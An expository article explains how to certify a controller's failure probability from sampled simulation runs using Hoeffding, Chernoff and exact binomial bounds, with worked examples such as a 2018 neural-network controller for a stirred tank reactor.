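# Certifying a failure probability from sampled states: Hoeffding bounds and the sampling distribution

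## What does a certificate from sampled states claim?

A sampling certificate is an upper bound on how often a system fails, calculated from a random sample of test runs and given with a chosen confidence. A typical certificate is "The controller fails from at most 1% of starting states, with 99% confidence." Engineers use these certificates for robots, vehicles and chemical plants whose controller (the component that turns measurements into actions) is a neural network or another program too complicated to analyse exhaustively. Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence statements of this kind in the 1930s, and people have misread them since then.

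### Why engineers test

The alternative to testing is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system never fails. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain that a proof has to account for every possible execution, and the number of executions becomes enormous because a failure unfolds over many time steps. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analyzing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

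A proof also needs a written-out model of the machine and its surroundings. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that engineers often have a simulator but rarely closed-form equations for a legged robot on rough ground, or a robot hand holding an object of unknown friction.

Testing requires only a simulator. The tester treats the system as a black box, feeding in a starting state and recording what happens. The number of runs needed does not depend on the system's size, so the bounds that Vincent and colleagues derive need no more runs for a hand with twenty joints than for a pendulum. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019) reports that, for probabilistic models with uncertain parameters, the required number of samples likewise does not depend on how many states the model has. However,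 each run takes more computation as the system becomes more complex.

### The terms

One test case in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) is a car that brakes automatically behind another car. The *state* is the list of quantities that determine the situation at the start, such as the cars' speeds and the gap between them. It can also include uncertain constants, such as the mass of the car. A *run* is one trajectory of the system from a starting state, here ten seconds of simulated driving. The *failure indicator* $Z$ equals 1 if the cars collide during the run and 0 otherwise.

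The tester also needs a distribution $D$ over starting states, that is, a rule for how likely each state is to come up. Dietrich and colleagues use the uniform distribution over the states from which a simplified model predicts safe braking. The *failure probability* under $D$ is then

$$p_D = \Pr(Z = 1) \quad \text{for a run started from a state drawn from } D.$$

If the system behaves randomly, so that two runs from the same state can end differently, $p_D$ also averages over that randomness. $p_D$ is meaningful only when $D$ is specified, because the same car has different failure probabilities under a distribution of mostly short gaps and one of mostly long gaps.

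Nobody knows $p_D$, so the tester draws $n$ states, starts a run from each, and computes the *observed failure fraction*

$$\hat p = \frac{Z_1 + \dots + Z_n}{n}.$$

The draws have to be *independent and identically distributed*: every state comes from $D$, and no draw influences another. The fraction will usually land near $p_D$ without hitting it. To allow for an unluckily mild sample, the tester adds a *margin* $\epsilon$ to it. How large the margin must be depends on the *error level* $\delta$, the largest chance the tester will accept of issuing a false bound. The certificate is the statement $p_D \le \hat p + \epsilon$, and the procedure that produces it must satisfy

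$$\Pr\left(p_D \le \hat p + \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

whatever the value of $p_D$. The quantity $1 - \delta$ is the *confidence*.

Suppose the tester starts 64,000 runs and counts 256 collisions, or 0.4%. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a margin just under 0.6 percentage points. The certificate is therefore "at most 1% of starting states fail, with 99% confidence". Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, obtained the same bound and confidence level for a learned controller of a chemical reactor.

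### The two probabilities

The 1% is an upper bound on the chance that a new starting state drawn from $D$ leads to a collision. If the bound is true, 10,000 such starts would produce at most 100 collisions on average.

The 99% confidence refers to the random draw of the 64,000 states used to compute the bound. If the tester repeated the whole procedure twice, each time with 64,000 new states, the count might be 231 the second time and 274 the third, which would move the bound to 0.96% and then to 1.03%. The true value $p_D$ would not change. Over many repetitions, at most one bound in a hundred would fall below $p_D$. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) makes the same distinction in its own guarantee, separating the randomness of the next system drawn from the randomness of the sample that set the threshold.

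Vincent and colleagues did this repetition on a simulated four-legged robot. A run counted as a failure if the robot's torso left its normal height range, and the randomness came from the starting state. They set the error level at 20%, computed a bound from 100 runs, and repeated this 1,000 times with new runs. Some of the bounds were false because they fell below the true failure probability, but at least 80% were correct, as the theory requires.

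Once the sample is drawn, the bound and $p_D$ are both fixed numbers, so the bound either holds or does not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for reading the 99% as the probability that this particular bound is true. Neyman himself asked whether the stated probability applies to a particular case and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

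A bound from a procedure with 99% confidence need not have a 99% chance of being right, as a deliberately silly procedure modelled on an example in the same paper shows. The procedure doesn't use the test runs. It draws a ticket at random from 100 numbered tickets and outputs a failure probability of zero if the ticket is number 100, or a bound of at most 100% otherwise. The bound is true at least 99% of the time, so the procedure has 99% confidence by the definition above. But if the car has just crashed in testing and the output is zero, nobody would give that bound a 99% chance of being right.

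The distinction also matters for sensible procedures when someone uses certificates to sort systems. Suppose a buyer tests 1,000 candidate controllers, 900 of which fail more than 1% of the time, and accepts those with a certified bound of 1% or less. Vincent and colleagues prove that such a test accepts an unsafe system with probability at most $\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.01$, on average at most nine of the 900 get through. If all 100 good controllers also pass, up to nine of the 109 accepted, about 8%, are bad. If the batch had contained no good controllers, every accepted one would be bad. The guarantee limits the share of false bounds among all the bounds the procedure issues, not among the favourable ones the buyer selects. To work out the chance that an accepted controller is safe, the buyer also needs to judge how common safe controllers were before testing. The statistician Arthur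 Bowley made much the same complaint when Neyman first presented the theory.

In the braking example, the controller is finished before testing starts, so $p_D$ is fixed and only the bound varies from sample to sample. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) treats a case where the sampled trajectories are also used to construct the object whose failure probability is being bounded, so that probability varies with the sample too. The confidence still refers to the draw of the sample, but the proof has to account for the construction step, which the calculation for a finished controller does not include.

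Even trained people often misread confidence statements. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and more experienced respondents did no better. Experts also disagree about which wordings are errors, and some would replace "confidence" with "compatibility". For a certificate, the safe reading of "with 99% confidence" is that the bound came from a procedure that issues false bounds at most 1% of the time.

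### What the two numbers leave open

A bound of 1% does not identify the states that fail. They may be scattered across the whole range or fill one corner of it, such as short gaps at high speed, where the car crashes every time. Both arrangements can produce 256 collisions in 64,000 runs. Dietrich and colleagues expect something like the second, with failures concentrated in regions that have low probability under $D$. The tester should publish the 256 failing states, but the certificate puts no useful limit on the failure rate inside such a corner.

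The certificate also doesn't measure severity, because the failure indicator is 1 for both a scraped bumper and a crash at motorway speed. To capture the difference, Vincent and colleagues give every run a cost and bound the *value-at-risk*, which is a cost that a chosen share of runs does not exceed, and the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average cost over the worst runs beyond that share. To bound the average, the tester must already know an upper limit on the cost, because otherwise an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be bad enough to make the average arbitrarily large.

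A certificate also depends on what counts as a failure and when a run ends. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tests three learned controllers that steer a simulated robot past hazards to a goal. The starting distribution is uniform over 256 fixed random seeds. A run fails if it incurs any safety cost, if the environment stops early, or if the simulation produces a non-finite value. A run ends when the robot reaches the goal, and the certificate does not cover later states, so driving into a hazard one second after arriving would not count as a failure. The definition of failure can also determine whether there is a certificate to report. These tests support a success probability above 50%, whereas an earlier study that required the robot to reach the goal before incurring any cost did not reach that figure.

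A certificate from sampled states does not protect against an adversary who chooses the starting state, because the adversary does not draw from $D$ and needs only one state that fails. If a system has a billion equally likely starting states, a true bound of 1% allows up to ten million of them to fail. Looking for those states is a separate task, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, in which a search algorithm picks conditions with the aim of causing a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Finding a crash this way proves that it can happen but does not show how often. A tester concerned about both accidents and attacks therefore needs both sampling and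 falsification.

### How a proof for every state differs

Write $X$ for the set of all starting states under consideration. A proof of safety establishes that

$$Z(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } X.$$

This line contains no distribution or error level. If it holds, the failure probability is zero under every distribution on $X$, and an adversary confined to $X$ cannot find a state that fails. A finite sample cannot establish this, because the margin stays above zero however many runs the tester adds. Even an exact failure probability of zero under $D$ would not prove it, because states that $D$ never produces could still fail, and so could isolated points in a continuous range, which have probability zero.

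The stronger result is sometimes possible for small systems. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (2023) constructs a fast approximation to a controller for a chemical reactor with two state variables. Its error stays below a chosen limit over the whole domain, so it needs no statistical validation. A neural network approximation of the same controller does need validation, and if it fails, the designer has to collect more data or change the network and then test again.

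A proof applies only to the model it assumes. In the braking example, Dietrich and colleagues compute a set of safe starting states on the assumption that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulate a car that can brake at only 3. Some of the supposedly safe states now end in a collision, and the researchers use sampling to measure the share that do. The sampled figure also depends on a model when the runs come from a simulator. Vincent and colleagues assume that their simulator matches the real system exactly, and acknowledge that this never quite holds in practice.

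## How does Hoeffding's inequality turn a failure count into a bound?

Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, limited how often a sample can be too mild for the margin to make up the difference. For $n$ independent runs started from states drawn from $D$, the limit is

$$\Pr\left(p_D - \hat p \ge \epsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

The certificate $p_D \le \hat p + \epsilon$ is false only when the observed failure fraction $\hat p$ is more than $\epsilon$ below $p_D$, so the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the certificate is false. That side doesn't depend on the unknown $p_D$ or on any property of the system. Nobody improved on Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of the theorems (Bentkus, 2004, *On Hoeffding's inequalities*).

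### Deriving the inequality

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity $W$ that is never negative. Write $\mathbb{E}[W]$ for the expected value of $W$, its average over many repetitions. Then for any $c > 0$,

$$\Pr(W \ge c) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[W]}{c}.$$

If the average repair bill is \$200, for example, at most one bill in ten can reach \$2,000, because those bills alone would bring the average up to \$200.

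Markov's inequality is weak when applied directly to a count. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) uses it to bound the chance of at least eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is five, so the bound is 5/8, while the true chance is about 5.5%. The bound is still 5/8 for at least 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, so more tosses don't tighten it.

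The bound becomes much stronger if one applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, a method that bears Herman Chernoff's name. Write $p$ for $p_D$ and let $Y_i = p - Z_i$, which is the amount by which the failure indicator of run $i$ falls short of its expected value. The $n$ shortfalls add up to $n(p - \hat p)$. Choose any positive number $\lambda$. Because the exponential function is increasing, the sum reaches $n\epsilon$ exactly when its exponential reaches $e^{\lambda n \epsilon}$, and therefore

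$$\Pr(p - \hat p \ge \epsilon) = \Pr\left(e^{\lambda(Y_1 + \dots + Y_n)} \ge e^{\lambda n\epsilon}\right) \le e^{-\lambda n\epsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(Y_1 + \dots + Y_n)}\right].$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of $n$ factors, one for each run. When the runs are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(Y_1 + \dots + Y_n)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Y_1}\right] \times \dots \times \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Y_n}\right].$$

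The proof uses independence only here, but the result can fail completely without it. If a tester did one run and copied its outcome 1,000 times, the observed failure fraction would be either 0 or 1, and adding more copies would not bring it closer to $p$.

It remains to bound a single factor. Hoeffding's lemma states that if $Y$ has expected value zero and always lies in an interval of width $w$, then

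$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Y}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 w^2/8}.$$

For a failure indicator the width is 1, because $Y$ equals $p$ when the run succeeds and $p - 1$ when it fails. The lemma then follows from a short calculation. Let $\varphi(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the expected value:

$$\varphi(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Y}\right] = \lambda p + \ln\left(1 - p + p e^{-\lambda}\right).$$

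Both $\varphi$ and its first derivative are zero at $\lambda = 0$. The second derivative equals $q(1-q)$, where

$$q = \frac{p e^{-\lambda}}{1 - p + p e^{-\lambda}}$$

lies between 0 and 1. The product $q(1-q)$ never exceeds 1/4, so Taylor's theorem gives $\varphi(\lambda) \le \lambda^2/8$.

The same bound covers variables that take values between the two endpoints. The exponential function is convex, so its graph between two points lies on or below the straight line joining them. Moving all the probability to the endpoints while keeping the same mean can therefore only increase $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y}]$, so a variable that takes only the endpoint values, like the failure indicator, is the worst case.

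Putting the pieces together gives

$$\Pr(p - \hat p \ge \epsilon) \le e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\epsilon}.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so one can choose $\lambda = 4\epsilon$, which minimizes the right-hand side. The exponent then becomes $2n\epsilon^2 - 4n\epsilon^2 = -2n\epsilon^2$, as in Hoeffding's result. With 1,000 runs and a margin of 0.0387, the chance of a false bound is at most 7.3% for $\lambda = 0.1$, 70% for $\lambda = 0.3$, and 5% for the best choice, about 0.155. Seldin points out that the best $\lambda$ does not depend on the sample, so one can fix it before collecting any data.

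For the coin, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of at least eight heads in ten tosses at about 17%, three times the true probability. For at least 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bound is below $10^{-78}$.

### The margin and the number of runs

To get a certificate, the tester sets the right-hand side equal to the error level $\delta$ and solves for the margin:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p_D \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

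with confidence $1 - \delta$.

Suppose 12 runs out of 1,000 fail and the tester chooses $\delta = 0.05$. The observed failure fraction is 0.012, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2 \cdot 1000)} \approx 0.0387$. The bound is $0.012 + 0.0387 = 0.0507$, so the failure probability is at most about 5.1%, with 95% confidence.

Roughly three quarters of that 5.1% is margin. The margin depends only on $n$ and $\delta$, so 1,000 runs with no failures still give a bound of 3.9%. This lets the tester calculate the margin before the first run. However, replacing $q(1-q)$ with 1/4 makes the margin larger than necessary when failures are rare, and tighter bounds avoid much of that excess.

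Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of runs needed for a chosen margin:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

| Margin | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 150 | 231 | 691 |
| 1 percentage point | 14,979 | 23,026 | 69,078 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,497,867 | 2,302,586 | 6,907,756 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than narrowing the margin. Reducing the chance of a false bound from one in 20 to one in a million takes less than five times as many runs, while making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. At one second per run, a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would need more than 17 days of continuous simulation.

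### One-sided and two-sided forms

The same proof with the signs reversed limits the chance that the sample is too harsh, with $\hat p$ above $p_D$ by $\epsilon$ or more. Adding the two chances gives the two-sided form:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p_D| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 12 failures in 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the two-sided margin is 4.3 percentage points. The upper bound rises from 5.1% to 5.5%, and the lower bound is negative, so it gives no information about the failure probability.

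A safety certificate needs only the upper bound, so the one-sided form is the right one. The two-sided form also gives a valid certificate, but it needs about 23% more runs for the same margin at 95% confidence, or 15% more at 99%.

### Why the outcome must have known limits

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages of quantities other than failure indicators, provided that each one has known limits. If every outcome lies between $a$ and $b$, the one-sided margin for the mean is

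$$(b - a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The factor $b - a$ comes from the width $w$ in Hoeffding's lemma. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the general theorem's bound weakens as the limits widen. A failure indicator has a range of 1 by construction, but a cost has no built-in limit. If the damage from a run always lies between \$0 and \$50,000, then 1,000 runs at 95% confidence give a margin of about \$1,935 on the average damage.

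Suppose a run costs \$1,000,000 with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise. The mean cost is \$100. The chance that 1,000 runs all miss the expensive event is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, in which case the observed average is zero. A tester who knows that the cost never exceeds \$1,000,000 can still use Hoeffding's inequality, but the margin is about \$38,700, nearly 400 times the true mean. Reducing the margin to \$100 would take about 150 million runs.

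If the tester knows no upper limit on the cost of a run, no procedure can give a finite 95% confidence bound on the mean cost that is valid for every possible cost distribution. Suppose a procedure reports a mean cost of at most $B$ dollars whenever 1,000 runs cost nothing. If a system's runs each cost $20{,}000 \times B$ dollars with probability 0.0001 and nothing otherwise, its mean cost is $2B$ dollars. Yet about 90% of 1,000-run samples contain no expensive run, and the procedure reports a false bound for each of them. The same argument works for any positive $B$, so a larger margin would not help.

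The tester can replace the cost with a failure indicator, such as "the damage exceeds \$10,000", and certify how often that happens, though not how much it costs. The tester can also cap the cost, counting every loss above \$50,000 as \$50,000. The bound then applies to the capped mean, which in the example is \$5 instead of \$100, so a report that didn't mention the cap would badly understate the expected loss.

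Bounded scores that combine several criteria also satisfy the condition. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) gives each run half a point for stability and half a point for satisfying all constraints. The score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on its mean. The paper presents this as a lower bound on the probability that a run meets both conditions, which does not follow. If 1% of runs are unstable and a different 1% violate a constraint, the mean score is 99% but only 98% of runs meet both conditions. An indicator that equals 1 only when a run meets both would avoid the problem.

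### Runs with different failure probabilities

The runs must be independent, but they need not all have the same failure probability. *Chapter 3 Concentration Inequalities*, a set of university lecture notes, states the theorem for variables that are "independent (but not necessarily identically distributed)". The derivation shows why this works. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the factor for each run separately, and the bound $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ is the same whatever that run's own failure probability $p_i$ may be. The certificate then applies to the average

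$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

When every state comes from $D$, this average is simply $p_D$.

Suppose a tester does 500 runs of a braking system on dry road and 500 on wet road, and 12 of the 1,000 fail. With 95% confidence, the average of the dry and wet failure probabilities is at most 5.1%. If the system never fails on dry road, the wet-road failure probability could be as high as 10.1% and still be consistent with this bound. To certify wet-road driving separately, the tester would use only the 500 wet runs. If 11 of the 12 failures occurred there, the observed fraction would be 2.2% and the margin 5.5 percentage points, for a bound of 7.7%.

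### The stirred tank reactor of 2018

Hertneck and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality in 2018 to certify a neural network that imitated a slower controller. They noted that their method resembled that of Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, who derived statistical guarantees from the Chernoff bound in 1997.

The slower controller was a *model predictive controller*. At every time step, such a controller uses a model of the machine to find the sequence of inputs that will give the best behaviour over the next stretch of time, then applies only the first input. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, explain that these repeated calculations can be too slow for fast machines or cheap hardware. A neural network trained on examples of the controller's decisions can replace each calculation with a single function evaluation. However,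 the network doesn't reproduce the decisions exactly, and it loses the original controller's guarantees of stability and safe operation unless the designer takes steps to preserve them.

Hertneck and colleagues tightened the original controller's constraints so that it would keep the system within its limits even if every input were off by up to a chosen amount $\eta$. They could then treat the network's imitation error as an input error. If the network stayed within $\eta$ of the original controller at every state along a run, a theorem guaranteed that the run would be stable and satisfy the constraints. An earlier design would have allowed an error of at most $10^{-41}$ in their example, far too small for a network to achieve.

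The test case was a standard simulated benchmark, a continuous stirred tank reactor. Its state was a temperature and a concentration, and the controller adjusted the flow of coolant to hold the reactor at an unstable operating point, where it would not stay without control. The coolant flow could range from 0 to 2, and the researchers set $\eta$ at 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of that range. They trained the network on 1.6 million examples taken from a regular grid of states.

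To validate the network, they drew starting states uniformly from the set where the original controller could solve its optimisation problem. Their indicator recorded success, the reverse of a failure indicator:

$$I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the imitation error is at most } \eta \text{ at every state along the run,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A run ended when the reactor came close enough to its operating point for a simple controller with a proven guarantee to take over. Scoring whole runs was important because runs from independently drawn starting states are independent of each other, but the states within a run are not. The test was stricter than necessary, since a single error above $\eta$ made a run fail even if the reactor stayed within its limits throughout.

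The researchers chose $\delta = 0.01$ and aimed to certify a success probability of at least 99%. They added runs until the bound passed, although the formula assumes that $n$ is fixed in advance. The validation stopped at 34,980 runs with a success fraction of 0.9987. They used the two-sided form, whose margin here is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 34{,}980}} \approx 0.0087.$$

They concluded, with 99% confidence, that the network would keep the reactor stable and within its constraints from at least 99% of starting states drawn uniformly from that set. The result barely met the target. Subtracting the margin from the rounded success fraction gives 0.98999..., just below the 0.99 target, so the unrounded fraction must have been slightly higher. The published figures are consistent with 44 or 45 failed runs, but 46 failures would have missed the target.

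The margin took up most of the permitted 1%. Even a network with no failed runs would have needed 26,492 runs to reach 99%. The one-sided form of the inequality would have given the actual network a bound of about 99.06% from the same data.

The theorem linking small imitation errors to safe operation had its own assumptions, and the researchers checked one of them numerically on a grid of states. The 99% confidence level did not account for possible error in that check.

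The whole procedure, from designing the controller to validating the network, took roughly 500 hours on a quad-core computer. Solving the original controller's problem took 0.71 seconds on average in a separate timing test, so generating the 1.6 million training examples one after another would alone take about 316 hours. Validation also needed the original controller, because computing the indicator required comparing that controller's decisions with the network's throughout each run. The researchers noted that doing the sampling and validation in parallel would cut the time. Once trained, the network needed 3 milliseconds per decision, more than 200 times faster than the original.

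### After the reactor

The method proved harder to apply to a robot arm. In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) trained a network with about five million parameters on some 50 million examples. The network took eight numbers for the arm's state and three for the target position as inputs, compared with two inputs for the reactor. It met a similar accuracy condition at only about 90% of sampled points, which the researchers called "not fully satisfactory" for guarantees on whole runs. A run must meet the condition at every step, so if the errors occurred independently, only about 12% of 20-step runs would be free of them. Errors along a real run tend to cluster, so the actual share could be higher. The researchers saw no failures in their reported experiments, but left the validation for future work.

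*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies the 2018 approach to a power tool whose simulated state updates every millisecond. It draws starting states independently, requires the error to stay within a limit throughout each run, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality.

Other researchers have tried to make the sampling step unnecessary. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to achieve a chosen error limit, so that under the paper's assumptions a theorem replaces the check afterwards. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also extends the original controller's guarantees to the network, and illustrates the result with 100 simulated runs from random starting states. None of the runs violated a constraint or exceeded the limit on imitation error. Under Hoeffding's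 inequality, 100 runs without a failure would only bound the failure probability at about 15% with 99% confidence, so any stronger guarantee has to come from the proof.

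## How much tighter are other bounds?

For 12 failures in 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.1% with 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound for the same data and confidence is 1.9%. The gap widens as failures become rarer. To certify a failure probability of one in 10,000, a tester needs at least 5,000 times as many runs with Hoeffding's inequality as with the exact bound.

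Hoeffding's bound is loose mostly because its proof uses a variance of 1/4 for every system. The variance of a failure indicator, which measures how much the outcome varies from run to run, is $p(1-p)$. It reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the system fails half the time. A controller that fails in 1.2% of runs has a variance of about 0.012, a twentieth of the value the proof uses.

Maurer and Pontil (2009) show in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* that if the true variance $V$ is known, the margin in a large sample shrinks to about $2\sqrt{V}$ times Hoeffding's. That is 22% of Hoeffding's margin for a controller that fails in 1.2% of runs, and 6% for one that fails in 0.1%.

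The rest of the excess margin comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential, which overstates the chance of a misleading sample. With 500 failures in 1,000 runs, the variance really is about 1/4, but Hoeffding's margin is still 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the exact bound.

### The Chernoff bound

The variance problem disappears if one keeps the exact expected value of the exponential instead of replacing it with Hoeffding's simpler limit. For any fraction $a$ below $p$ and any positive $\lambda$, the argument then gives

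$$\Pr(\hat p \le a) \le e^{\lambda n a}\left(1 - p + p e^{-\lambda}\right)^n.$$

The best choice is $\lambda = \ln\frac{p(1-a)}{a(1-p)}$, which turns the right-hand side into

$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(a \,\|\, p)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a \,\|\, p) = a \ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(a \,\|\, p)$ is the *relative entropy* between two coins, one that lands heads with probability $a$ and one with probability $p$. It is zero when the coins are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The certified bound is the largest $p$ that satisfies

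$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

There is no simple formula for this $p$, but a computer finds it immediately. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) solve a closely related problem in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* and note that it is a convex optimisation with a single unknown.

For 12 failures in 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the Chernoff bound is 2.25%. It is never looser than Hoeffding's, because $\mathrm{kl}(a \,\|\, p)$ is always at least $2(p-a)^2$, and replacing it with $2(p-a)^2$ gives Hoeffding's inequality. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's 1963 paper already contains a sharper result of this type.

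### The exact binomial bound

When every run has the same failure probability $p$, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, so a tester can calculate the chance of a low count instead of bounding it. The chance of at most $k$ failures in $n$ runs is

$$\mathrm{Bin}(k; n, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The chance of seeing so few failures falls as the failure probability $p$ rises. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least $\delta$. With 12 failures in 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.94%. The Hoeffding bound for the same data is 5.07%. If the controller's failure probability were that high, the chance of 12 or fewer failures would be below one in a billion.

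Vincent and colleagues give a short proof that the bound is valid. For a system with true failure probability $p$, the bound is false only if the tester sees a count $k$ so low that $\mathrm{Bin}(k; n, p)$ is below $\delta$. The highest such count and all the counts below it have a combined probability of less than $\delta$, so the procedure gives a false bound with probability less than $\delta$.

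They also cite a 2006 result by Wang that the one-sided exact bound is "unimprovable amongst non-randomized approaches". Consider the case of a rule that never gives a higher bound for fewer failures. Suppose it gives less than the exact bound for some count $k$. A system whose failure probability lies between the two bounds has more than a $\delta$ chance of producing $k$ or fewer failures, and whenever it does, the rule's bound is false.

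A randomised rule can give a slightly tighter bound by drawing a random number along with the count. This lets the chance of a false bound equal $\delta$ exactly, which whole-number counts usually prevent. However, two testers with identical data would then publish different certificates.

Vincent and colleagues note that many textbook intervals for a proportion, including the Wald and Wilson intervals, do not guarantee the stated confidence. The Wald upper bound is the observed failure fraction $\hat p$ plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, so it is zero after 1,000 runs with no failures. But a system that fails in 0.1% of runs has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

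*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) used the exact bound to test neural network controllers. One controlled a simulated two-legged robot, which had to walk a set distance within five seconds without falling, tilting too far or drifting sideways. Its network had layers of 400 neurons, too large for the verification tools of the time. Deciding whether the success probability was above or below a chosen threshold took an average of at most about 160 runs.

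The algorithm recalculated the error level after each batch of runs and stopped once it was low enough. This weakens the guarantee, because the exact bound holds for a single check after a fixed number of runs, and each further check adds another chance of error.

### The zero-failure rule

The exact bound has a simple formula when no run fails. A system with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the bound is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. To certify a failure probability of at most $u$, the tester needs

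$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-u)}$$

runs without a failure. For small $u$ this is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/u$, or about $3/u$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/u$ at 99%. The Chernoff bound gives the same answer, because $\mathrm{kl}(0 \,\|\, p)$ equals $-\ln(1-p)$.

| Bound to certify, 99% confidence | Exact binomial or Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 runs | 23,026 runs |
| 0.1% | 4,603 runs | 2,302,586 runs |
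| 0.01% | 46,050 runs | 230,258,510 runs |

All the figures assume that no run fails. Making the target ten times stricter takes ten times as many runs with the exact bound and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's inequality. At one second per run, certifying a failure probability of at most 0.01% takes about 13 hours with the exact bound and more than seven years with Hoeffding's.

### Allowing a few failures

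A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. The neural network that Hertneck and colleagues validated for a chemical reactor failed in about 0.13% of runs, comfortably below the 1% target. A network with that failure probability would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 459 runs. Allowing a few failures takes more runs but makes the test much less likely to reject a good system:

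| Failures allowed | Runs needed to certify 1% at 99% confidence | Chance that a system failing in 0.13% of runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 55% |
| 1 | 662 | 79% |
| 2 | 838 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,001 | 96% |

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, prove a theorem for tests of this kind that also covers several controllers at once. Suppose the tester runs $M$ candidate controllers on the same $n$ random scenarios and passes each one that fails at most $k$ times. With confidence $1-\delta$, every controller that passes has a failure probability of at most $u$, provided that

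$$\mathrm{Bin}(k; n, u) \le \frac{\delta}{M}.$$

Dividing $\delta$ by $M$ ensures that the chances of error for the individual controllers add up to at most $\delta$. The theorem also gives a formula for a sufficient number of runs:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{u}\left(k + \ln\frac{M}{\delta} + \sqrt{2k \ln\frac{M}{\delta}}\right).$$

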